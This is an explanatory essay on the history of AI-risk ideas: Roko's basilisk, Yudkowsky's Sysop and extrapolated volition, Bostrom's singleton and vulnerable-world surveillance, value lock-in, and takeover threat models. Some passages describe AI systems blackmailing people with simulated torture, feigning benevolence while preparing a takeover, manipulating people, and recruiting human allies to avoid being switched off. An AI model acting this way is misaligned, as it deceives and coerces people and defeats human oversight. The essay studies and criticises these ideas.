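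Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning takes place, including inside a copy of itself or a predictor's model of it. Such an agent cooperates with its copy and takes one box from Omega. His 2010 paper, about 120 pages long, deferred the formal statement of the theory. The cryptographer Wei Dai developed a related theory, updateless decision theory, in which the agent picks the best overall policy for responding to whatever it might observe and then sticks to it.

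### Simulated people

Nobody has a person's source code, and Omega's methods are unknown, but the usual suggestion is that a superintelligence could predict the player's choice by simulating them. If a mind is a pattern of information processing that happens to run on a brain, a sufficiently detailed model of that brain would make the same choice as the player.

Such a model might also have feelings. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the danger "mind crime". A machine studying human psychology might simulate trillions of people, experiment on them, and delete them when it had learned enough. If they were conscious, the machine would be causing suffering and killing on an enormous scale, perhaps without any malice. Yudkowsky had raised the same worry in 2008, when he proposed looking for a test that could certify that a model was definitely not a person.

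The worry that a predictor's models of people could suffer assumes that software can be conscious, which philosophers dispute. It also assumes that good prediction requires a model detailed enough to be a candidate for consciousness, which is often false. A doorman can predict which tenants will pay late without having copies of them in his head that could suffer. A machine that needed only 60 per cent accuracy in Newcomb's game could probably use an equally crude model.

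In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, published a LessWrong post in which an AI confined to a box threatens its guard. It says that unless he releases it, it will simulate several million conscious copies of him and torture them, and that he may be one of the copies. If a million copies share the guard's memories and he thinks he is equally likely to be any of them or the original, his chance of being the original is one in 1,000,001. A month later Armstrong wrote a post about "acausal blackmail", in which the parties cannot communicate or affect one another and act only on their models of each other. The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, includes both posts in its history of the idea.

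### Roko's argument

On 23 July 2010 the respected LessWrong contributor Roko, then an intern at the Singularity Institute, published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people for not doing enough to create it.

The argument assumes that people succeed in building a superintelligence, which becomes a singleton and pursues what Yudkowsky called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would jointly want if they knew more and had thought it through. More than 150,000 people die every day, and the machine could save many of them, so by its own values it should have existed as early as possible. Donations to reduce existential risk make its arrival sooner and more likely. The machine would therefore want people in 2010 to have donated everything they could spare.

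The singleton cannot send potential donors a message, but they can think about it. If they expect punishment for holding back, some will give more. Roko wrote that the singleton "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income. He called this unjust and "oh-so-very utilitarian".

The motive to carry out such a threat comes from the decision theories that favour one-boxing. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains it with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has a complete copy of Bob's source code before anyone has built him. The code makes him do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice reads the code and pays. If Bob were a causal reasoner, she would see that in his code and keep her money, because once he existed her decision would be in the past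 and he would gain nothing by punishing her. A Bob who reasons like a one-boxer sees that Alice's model of him and his own behaviour come from the same code. He would punish her for not paying because she pays only if she can see that he would.

Only someone who foresees the threat can respond to it, so the machine would have most reason to punish people who had considered this argument. Reading the post therefore seemed dangerous, so LessWrong users named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and after "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford about images that destroy the minds of those who see them.

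The machine could punish donors who were still alive when it arrived. To punish those who had died, it would have to simulate them from whatever records survived. The threat of a simulation being punished would frighten someone in 2010 only if they regarded a copy's pain as their own. Yudkowsky holds that an exact copy of a person is that person, a view that RationalWiki traces to discussions on the Extropian mailing list.

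Roko's proposed escape was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate any winnings. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so the buyer would win in some branch and would have done their part for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

Roko used Yudkowsky's decision theory to argue against Yudkowsky's plan for Friendly AI. He concluded that people should not build a machine that pursued extrapolated volition in this way, and in the comments he asked for a design that "can't use negative incentives" on those who work to reduce existential risk. Later retellings often present the basilisk as a way to extract donations, which is nearly the opposite of what he concluded.

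### The ban and the readers

Yudkowsky replied the next day, calling Roko an idiot and telling readers in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He wrote that only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat, and that the sensible policy was to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He then deleted the post and its comments, with a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and banned the subject from the site.

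The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the basilisk famous. RationalWiki became the main source on it, and in 2014 *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Outsiders reasonably inferred from the ban that the community believed the argument. LessWrong users who did not believe it could hardly say so on their own forum. Moderators also deleted refutations, so people frightened by the argument had trouble finding counterarguments.

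Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko was right about a benevolent AI. He wrote on Reddit that he was shocked that Roko would immediately publish an idea that Roko himself believed endangered its readers. He also feared that some variant of the idea might work, and saw no benefit to anyone in having it online. He called deleting the post "a huge mistake".

His defence relies on the idea of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The basilisk hardly fits that definition, because Yudkowsky thought the argument was false. The harm for which there is some evidence is anxiety, which false ideas can also cause.

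It is unclear how many people the basilisk distressed. Roko's post mentions one person at the Singularity Institute who had terrible nightmares about the possibility. RationalWiki's editors received emails from worried LessWrong readers who knew the idea was silly but could not stop thinking about it. Roko said a few months later that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

The only substantial figures come from a survey in spring 2016, which had 3,083 respondents according to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016). Of the 1,606 who answered a question about whether the basilisk had ever made them anxious, 8.8 per cent said it had, and another 11.8 per cent said it had but that they worried about everything. Of the 1,518 who answered a question about the longest time they had spent worrying about it, 93 had worried for a day or more, including 13 who had worried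 for a month or more. The published commentary says that 93.8 per cent of those who had worried did so for an hour at most, but that percentage includes people who had never worried. Without them it is 88 per cent. The survey may also have missed people badly upset by the idea, if they had left the community before 2016 or skipped the questions.

In the survey, about 72 per cent of those who answered said Roko's argument was incorrect, and 23 per cent said it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Only 75 people, or 5 per cent, called it simply correct, and eight of those had said earlier that they didn't know what the argument was. Commenters had also rejected it in 2010. The community's embarrassment is therefore mostly about how its founder handled the post, and about shared premises from which a clever member could build such an argument.

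### Why the threat fails

The simplest objection is that a benevolent machine would not torture people. Humans are strongly averse to torture, and a system that correctly extrapolated human values would presumably be too. Yudkowsky put the probability of a Friendly AI doing this at about zero and added that if he expected a design to do it, he would build a different one. This objection answers the scenario as Roko described it, but a machine with other values might still make threats.

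Once any such machine exists, torturing people for their past donations uses up resources without making its creation any earlier. A causal decision theorist would conclude that the machine has no reason to carry out the punishment. Yudkowsky could not rely on that argument, because he had spent years arguing against the same reasoning in Newcomb's problem. If a rational agent can turn down $1,000 because of what someone predicted yesterday, it might also carry out a pointless punishment because of what someone predicted in 2010.

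But the basilisk reverses the roles in Newcomb's game. The superintelligence is now the player, and the human being has to be Omega. Let a be the share of people who will help if the future machine really is going to punish, and b the share who will help if it is not. Let V be what the machine would gain if everyone helped, and C the cost of punishing. Even for a machine that reasons like a one-boxer, a policy of punishing pays only if

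(a − b) × V > C.

Because the machine cares about 150,000 deaths a day, V is vast, and even a tiny difference between a and b would be enough to justify punishing, just as 50.05 per cent is enough for Omega. But people in 2010 had the same blog posts in front of them whether or not a machine built decades later would turn out to be vindictive. If they cannot tell the two cases apart, a equals b, and the machine only loses by punishing. It would much prefer that people believe the threat without its having to carry it out. Alice could rule out such a bluff only because she had Bob's code. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me," knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they were trying.

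A defender could say that careful reasoners might have some slight idea of what a rational machine would do, which would make a slightly larger than b. But if people refuse to give in whatever they foresee, a and b are equal again, and the machine has no reason to make the threat. Yudkowsky describes a milder form of refusal for a game in which two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. He considers $5 fair. If the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less on average than the $5 from a fair split. The idea is sensible but not yet proven. LessWrong's page concedes that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, or shown which of these decision theories would lead an agent to give in to it.

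A dissenting LessWrong post, *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, argues that the machine could simulate roughly average human minds thinking the same thoughts, or whole classes of people with similar worldviews, instead of finding particular people. This avoids the problem of lost records about the dead, but it doesn't help the living predict what the machine will do. It also weakens the threat, because a reader has less reason to identify with an average stranger than with an exact copy.

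RationalWiki lists about a dozen conditions that must all be true for the threat to work, and points out that each added condition makes a story less probable, even if it makes the story more gripping. The conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives only a rough estimate. Roko put the chance of harm at about 1 in 500, but a small probability doesn't settle the matter if the punishment is terrible enough. Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for living as a Christian in case God exists, has the same structure. Beth Singler (2018), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats the basilisk as implicit religion, a commitment that works like religion among people who don't call it that.

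The standard reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and some of them may punish the people who took his advice. Likewise, for every possible machine that would torture people for failing to help it, one can imagine a rival that would torture them for helping the first. Yudkowsky made this point in the original discussion, and Roko accepted it in 2020. The two threats need not cancel exactly, because people are trying to build some kinds of AI and not others, so the possible machines are not all equally likely. But a believer in the basilisk would have to show which kind of machine is more likely, and by enough to act on, while knowing almost nothing about the machines' motives.

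One believer, Ziz LaSota, led the Zizians, a small breakaway group that the authorities have linked to several killings. LaSota wrote of coming to expect endless torture by an alliance of unfriendly AIs for continuing to try to save the world, according to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, which takes the passage from a 2025 report in *The New York Times*. This reverses Roko's threat, in which the machine punishes people who do too little to save the world.

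## One system that oversees everything

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought a benevolent superintelligence would probably set up a "Sysop", a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. The word is old slang for the system operator who ran a computer bulletin board. Yudkowsky hoped such a machine would protect everyone. Nothing would be strong enough to stop it, which was also why Roko's machine, described nine years later, could torture people.

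### The Sysop Scenario

A computer's operating system gives each program some memory and stops it from writing to memory that belongs to another program. The Sysop would do much the same with matter. Yudkowsky's glossary calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could ask the Sysop for almost anything, including superintelligence of their own. But it would refuse to kill anyone for them, to give them more than their share of the Solar System, or to upload anyone (copy their mind into a computer) against their will.

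In his sketch of how it might begin, the AI develops nanotechnology by the quickest route, turns itself into the Sysop and sweeps the Earth with microscopic robots. It then lets each of the six billion people alive choose between staying on Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth of the Solar System to live on. Uploaded people could make so many copies of themselves within seconds that each had too little to live on, so anyone who created a new citizen might have to give it enough computing power to support it. The Sysop would also watch Earth, in case somebody there used a home computer to create an AI and torment it.

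Yudkowsky hoped that people would hardly notice the system, and wrote that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". A person who hated interference could do what he liked with his own matter, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, his controls would return an "illegal operation" error.

The Sysop would need to know far more to block the torment than to block the laser. To block the laser, it only has to check what a piece of matter is about to do to somebody else's property. It doesn't need to foresee the attempt. To block the torment, it has to recognise a suffering mind inside someone's software, and there is no agreed test for that. Inspecting programs in advance would not be enough, because Turing's result about programs that never finish also means that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever reach the harmful part. The Sysop would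 have to watch every computation as it ran and refuse to run any it could not understand, which would leave people no privacy even if it otherwise stayed out of their way.

### The aggressor and the hell polis

Yudkowsky developed the scenario in response to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in "polises", computers a few metres across with trillions of inhabitants. Everyone is free, immortal, rich and peaceful. Yudkowsky doubted this could last. If each new superintelligence founded its own polis, he argued, one would eventually be an aggressor, just as turning over cards eventually produces the ace of spades. It would devour everyone not protected by another superintelligence.

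If each system independently has probability p of being an aggressor, the chance that n systems include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent for 100 systems and only 0.7 per cent for 500. With p at 0.1 per cent, it falls more slowly but still reaches 0.7 per cent at 5,000 systems.

But a group of AI systems, unlike a pack of cards, may not contain an ace. AI builders also copy one another, so their systems may share the same risks. Suppose there is an even chance that the standard method of building these systems is perfectly safe, and that otherwise each system has a 2 per cent chance of being an aggressor. The average risk per system is still 1 per cent, but 500 systems would include no aggressor about half the time and about ten the other half.

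An aggressor also has to win. Let p be the chance that a system is bad, here 1 per cent, and d the chance that a bad system overwhelms all the others. With 100 systems, the risk of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − pd)¹⁰⁰. A lone Sysop has the same 1 per cent chance of being bad, but nobody would be left to resist it. The two risks are equal when d is about 1 per cent, so the group is safer only if it would defeat more than about 99 aggressors in 100. This result favours Yudkowsky more than one might expect, but it assumes that the lone system was made as carefully as the others. If a race for sole control raised the lone system's chance of being bad to 10 per cent, the group would need to defeat only about nine aggressors in ten.

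Yudkowsky wrote that whether offence beats defence at the limits of technology "could go either way". If offence wins, an aggressor could break into a polis. His second argument covers the case in which defence wins. The ruler of a polis with perfect walls could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. He called this a hell polis.

In an intermediate case, a polis's defenses hold against one attacker but fail against 99 acting together. The polises could then police one another without a Sysop. To do so reliably, they would have to inspect each other's computers and agree on when to attack, and an alliance that could do both would already be close to a single authority.

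Yudkowsky called all this "simply my personal opinion" and denied that an AI's programmers should decide it. A benevolent AI would set up a Sysop only if the facts favoured one. Evidence that neither danger was real would remove the reason for it, as would evidence that living under a Sysop would cause more misery than hell polises. He also thought that power corrupts humans because they evolved that way, and that other minds need not share the weakness, but he treated this too as a factual claim on which the decision depended. That claim now seems poor reassurance, because in 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. Such a machine would be dangerous even if power had not corrupted it.

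### Asking humanity

Three years later, Yudkowsky was less concerned with what the overseer would do than with who should decide. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should act on humanity's extrapolated wishes, meaning what people would want if they were wiser and had "grown up farther together", influencing one another as real people do. Roko later took this goal for granted.

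Yudkowsky's example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would respect his decision, while handing him box B would respect what Yudkowsky called his volition. The AI would work out everybody's volition on much larger questions and act where the results agreed. A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a muddled one held by 60 per cent, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules within two days of writing them. He worried that a system that began by requiring compromise could never drop the requirement, and he left both versions in the text.

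The proposal concerns only a first step. Humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace the procedure with a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. If people chose to live under it, Yudkowsky guessed that it should set a few background rules and leave individual lives alone. These rules would work like laws of nature and be simple enough for anyone to learn. He gave aging and death as an example of a rule already in force, one he would gladly repeal. A Sysop could still be the result, but only because people wanted one.

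This makes oversight depend on prediction more than the Sysop's ban on lasers did. The AI needs a model of what billions of people would think after years of reflection that none of them has done. Yudkowsky didn't ask for perfect accuracy. He suggested it might be enough for the AI to be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some measure. Errors about individuals partly cancel in such a total, but he feared that a ban on conscious simulations might distort every model in the same direction, and those errors would not cancel. If humanity proved too unpredictable, the AI was supposed to stop.

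He also considered a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could abandon the project at any time before the final launch, but they could never adjust the result to their taste. After the launch, they would have no special power.

### Singletons and black balls

Bostrom's term "singleton", the single top-level authority described earlier, applies to the Sysop and to many other arrangements. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a democratic world republic could be one, and so could a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A superintelligent singleton might be virtually undetectable in daily life and do no more than enforce certain background conditions, which is very nearly Yudkowsky's scenario. But a singleton need not be kind. According to LessWrong's *Singleton*, it might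 equally obliterate a civilization on coming to power.

Bostrom wants a good singleton mainly because it could solve coordination problems. Independent powers can drift into an arms race that none of them wants, or waste the resources of space by rushing to claim them first. The drawback is the loss of outside correction. When a state ruins its economy today, people emigrate, rivals overtake it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because no independent power would exist outside it.

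Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and international bodies. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because empires also break up, and the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193. Bostrom also noted that better surveillance and lie detection could help a central authority, while cryptography could hinder it. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the separate question of whether one AI could get far enough ahead to become a singleton.

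Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave a different reason for watching everyone. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were only grey, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He then imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that case, scientists could not keep the secret for long, because others would rediscover it, and no government could confiscate all the glass.

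Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing forbidden things, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

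Ordinary policing would fail because it would have to stop almost every attempt. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, a population of eight billion would include about 800 such people. Keeping the chance of even one success below 1 per cent would mean stopping all but about one attempt in 80,000. The ace of spades argument applies here to people instead of superintelligences. If each day the watchers wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million, they would also have 8,000 false alarms to deal with.

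Bostrom concluded that a general ability to survive black balls would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before anyone invented the dangerous technology. The four possible remedies he discussed also include restricting technological development and narrowing the range of human motives. The Next Web (2019) called the four terrifying. Critics remember the "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras pointing in all directions, whose recordings an AI would check for suspicious behaviour. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, reports that he suggested it in a conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED. But Bostrom told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and the text supports him. He called the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he added that nobody could reasonably be confident it was false. He also described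 narrower protections, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA-synthesis machines to anyone.

### Moloch and the Gardener

An aggressive superintelligence and a home-made nuclear bomb both involve a malicious actor, but some of Bostrom's other black balls do not, such as a profitable process with disastrous side effects for the whole world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote one of the most widely read blogs in the rationalist community, had already used traps of that kind to argue for central control. His 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" is named after the child-devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and uses "Moloch" to mean competition that leaves everybody worse off.

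One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers run one, each makes $700. A farmer who then switches his off makes $999, because he saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, while the others drop to $699. The other farmers have the same incentive, so they switch theirs off too, until the lake is filthy and everyone is back at zero, even though none of them is wicked and all of them can see what is happening.

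Alexander thought that technology would make such traps worse. Today competition still needs healthy workers and willing customers, but better machines would let it drop one human value after another. His remedy was to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and he took the point of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to be that people could actually build one. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since questioned this wish for control.)

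*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, accepts that perverse incentives cause many of the world's problems but finds the essay too gloomy about competition and selfishness. For traps of ordinary size, the evidence supports the reply. In work that won her a Nobel prize in economics, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many cases of fishermen and farmers who had managed shared waters and pastures for generations by watching one another and fining cheats. The thousand fish farmers in Alexander's example could hire an inspector. His argument is stronger where no inspector has authority over the parties, as in an arms race between great powers, but even there the remedy is an agreement about weapons. The case for a Gardener over the universe needs a further argument.

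### Keeping a goal for a billion years

Bostrom mentioned in 2005 that a singleton might be perpetually stable. Effective altruists later made this a separate subject, which they called "lock-in". William MacAskill, in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), defined value lock-in as an event that causes one set of values to persist for an extremely long time. Rulers have often wanted their values to persist, but they die and their heirs have different ideas. An AI that governed on a ruler's behalf could keep running indefinitely.

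In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded that institutions run by advanced AI could probably pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, unless something outside stopped them.

The first requirement is to store the goals without damage. A single copy decays, but several copies can repair one another. Suppose a computer keeps nine copies of every bit, compares them once a year, and resets any that disagree with the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during the year, the majority is wrong only when at least five of the nine flip together. The chance of that is about

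126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸.

A 10¹⁵-bit (125-terabyte) description of an institution's goals would go through 10²⁴ such comparisons in a billion years. The chance of even one bit ending up wrong is about one in 8,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or a faulty repair program could damage many at once, so a careful institution would scatter them widely and use different machines.

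The meaning of a text can change even when its words are perfectly preserved. American judges have disputed the same few words of their constitution for over two centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing an interpreter along with the text. An institution could save a complete copy of an AI that understands and shares its founders' goals, restart it whenever a hard case comes up, and ask it whether its successors are still faithful to those goals. The restarted copy would not have drifted over the intervening centuries, but it would have to learn enough about them to judge the new case, and what it learns might change its mind. Restarting many copies and teaching them in different ways would expose some of these changes, but not a change that occurred in every copy.

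The institution must also survive its enemies. "AGI and Lock-In" argues that it could last for millions of years or more if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The paper does not say that this is likely. Digital storage almost completely solves the easiest problem, which is preserving the institution's goals, but it does not show that anyone could get the right goals into the machine in the first place.

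### Benevolence and tyranny

Christian Rovner questioned Yudkowsky about extrapolated volition in 2004 and was troubled that the system could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky admitted that it could. As he then understood his design, 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. But he would not write a bill of rights into the first version, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He argued that a libertarian who fixed the rules for everyone for ever would also be imposing a philosophy on humankind. He added that a collective system could later vote to set individuals free, but a system of sovereign individuals could never vote to become collective again. He used infants as a test case, arguing that an AI that served each baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into a strange super-infant instead of letting it grow up, since only its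 parents' intentions and its genes direct it towards adulthood.

Philosophers in the republican tradition would object even to an overseer that never coerced anybody. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, holds that people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them at will, just as a slave with a kindly master is still a slave. By that standard, what matters is whether people control the Sysop, not how well it treats them. Extrapolated volition does not give them that control, even though the machine is meant to act on their own wishes, because these are the wishes of imaginary, improved people, and the real ones cannot overrule them. When someone asked what happens if a person disagrees with the result, Yudkowsky replied that it would be silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. He added that the result would have no moral authority and that nobody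 need change their opinions to suit it.

Gillis (2018) makes an anarchist version of the objection in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name. Gillis thinks that the hope of controlling AI betrays transhumanism, and quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom defended people's freedom to alter their bodies against "any would-be world controllers". He also doubts that total control would work. A "superintelligent Stalin" could no more satisfy the desires locked up in billions of complicated brains than it could crack certain kinds of encryption, and every new technology gives rebels another way to attack. The argument about desires counts against a machine that plans everyone's life, but much less against a Sysop, which enforces a few prohibitions and leaves people to satisfy their own desires. Gillis instead wants open sharing of discoveries and severe sanctions on anything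 that looks like a path to uncontested power. Somebody would have to notice such a path in time, so his free society would also need a lot of mutual watching, though with no one at the centre.

Bostrom defends surveillance by comparing harms. He wrote that even people who are deeply suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticises his case for surveillance and world government. In the comments, a reader objected that Bostrom discusses the dangers of both and would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk. The essayist conceded the point and noted that Bostrom argues only "pro tanto", offering one consideration to weigh against others.

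Most people could accept that comparison and still disagree about what is "truly necessary". Nobody can know that a black ball is in the urn until someone draws it, and by then it may be too late to build the system. A government that wanted the cameras for other reasons could also claim they were necessary. If lock-in is possible, the effects of choosing the wrong people to run the system might also last far longer than any earlier tyranny.

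### Later views

Yudkowsky still regards extrapolated volition as an ideal, but he no longer offers it as a plan for the first superintelligence. LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page he helped write that was last updated in 2023, recommends it only to someone "extremely confident" of being able to align an AI with complicated goals. He doesn't think anyone is close to that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Their plan still involves worldwide oversight, but by governments, which would monitor even small clusters of advanced chips. They suggested a limit of about eight of the best chips of 2024.

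In a 2025 working paper, Bostrom made the case for an arrangement far from a world government, in which companies would develop human-level AI under government regulation and investors in any country could buy shares. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings. Humanity survives only in the ending where a small committee controls the superintelligence, and the authors said they did not endorse many of the choices that led there.

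MacAskill remains worried about lock-in and wants to preserve a wide range of moral views for as long as possible. He has acknowledged the paradox that a society may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else. Finnveden has turned to the danger of concentrated power. In 2025 he, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, for instance by building secret loyalties into the systems that a government or army comes to depend on.

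## The view that danger does not require omniscience

Yudkowsky's Sysop would have had to watch every computation in the Solar System. A machine would need far less to defeat humanity, and most people who write about AI risk today argue only that an AI becomes dangerous once it has a large enough advantage over its opponents, however much it still doesn't know. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes the risk of takeover as the risk that advanced AI might have the wrong goals and be "able to overpower humanity".

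### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technology and other resources for complete world domination. How much is enough depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*.

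In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a weekly post for an online group reading the book, Joshua Fox suggested the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men, though neither knew much about its people when he landed. Other readers objected that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, carried diseases to which local people had no immunity, and gained large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. His reply answers the objection about allies but not the one about disease, which contributed greatly to the conquests and required no cleverness from the Spaniards.

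*Superintelligence 8*, the group's summary of Bostrom's next chapter, gives his list of the six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He calls these "superpowers", and an AI has one only if it is substantially better at that task than the rest of civilization combined. An AI can use one ability to gain others. For example, one that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. In his takeover scenario, the machine first improves itself, then pretends to be nice while it prepares, which an all-controlling machine would not need to do. Finally, it acts in the open, perhaps starting by killing people.

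The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence would bring an equal gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence among people to a human among mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant among mice, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not run the world. One reader in the group suggested that humans owe their position to their skill at passing on knowledge, not to general intelligence. But copies of a program can share what they learn much more easily than people can, which makes this suggestion less reassuring.

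Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that even AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity by force of numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036. He estimated that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money and buy hardware to run more copies.

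Karnofsky's argument does not depend on any of the three claims, but it relies heavily on what he assumes for the sake of argument, that the copies all want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. People could switch off the servers, but he expects the AIs would get round this by recruiting human allies to rent property and computers for them.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares do expect machines much more intelligent than people. Their 2025 book argues that developers grow an AI by training it instead of designing it piece by piece, so they cannot choose its goals precisely. A superintelligence would therefore probably want something other than human welfare. Almost anything it wanted would take matter and energy that people need, and it would win a conflict with them.

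*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humanity would get only one try at controlling a superintelligence, though it doesn't call the problem unsolvable. Steven Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this through the book's comparison with space probes. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a craft enters its atmosphere, and by then they can no longer bring the craft back for repairs.

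The book keeps a comparative version of the prediction claim, in which the AI has to predict and steer the world better than its opponents do. It also keeps a weaker version of the learning claim. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the book's online supplement, still praises Einstein for working out relativity "from so little data", but accepts that even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results. The book's argument does not need the oversight claim, because the AI it describes could kill everyone without being able to watch everyone or govern well afterwards.

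### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people can be confident a more intelligent mind would win even if they cannot tell what it will do. He imagined Garry Kasparov playing chess against "Mr. G", a lower-ranked grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. If asked to guess either man's next move, he would name the one that looked best to him. But he would still expect Kasparov to win.

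He also described a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of prediction. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score per game of

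E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should take about 91 points from a hundred games. The formula contains nothing about openings, tactics or the position on the board. The stronger player doesn't need to have solved chess, and nobody has.

The best chess engine, Stockfish, has a rating of about 3700, compared with the human record of 2882, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. With a gap of 818 points, the best human in history would score about one point in every 110 games. This estimate is rough because engines and people seldom play each other and their ratings come from separate pools.

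Elo ratings summarise thousands of past games, but no such record exists for superintelligences against humanity. Someone who expects the machine to win has to argue separately that its lead would be closer to 400 points than to 40, since a 40-point lead would give it an expected score of only 0.56. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a critique on LessWrong, makes the related complaint that people often explain an AI's advantage by its "intelligence", which yields no new predictions about what the AI would do.

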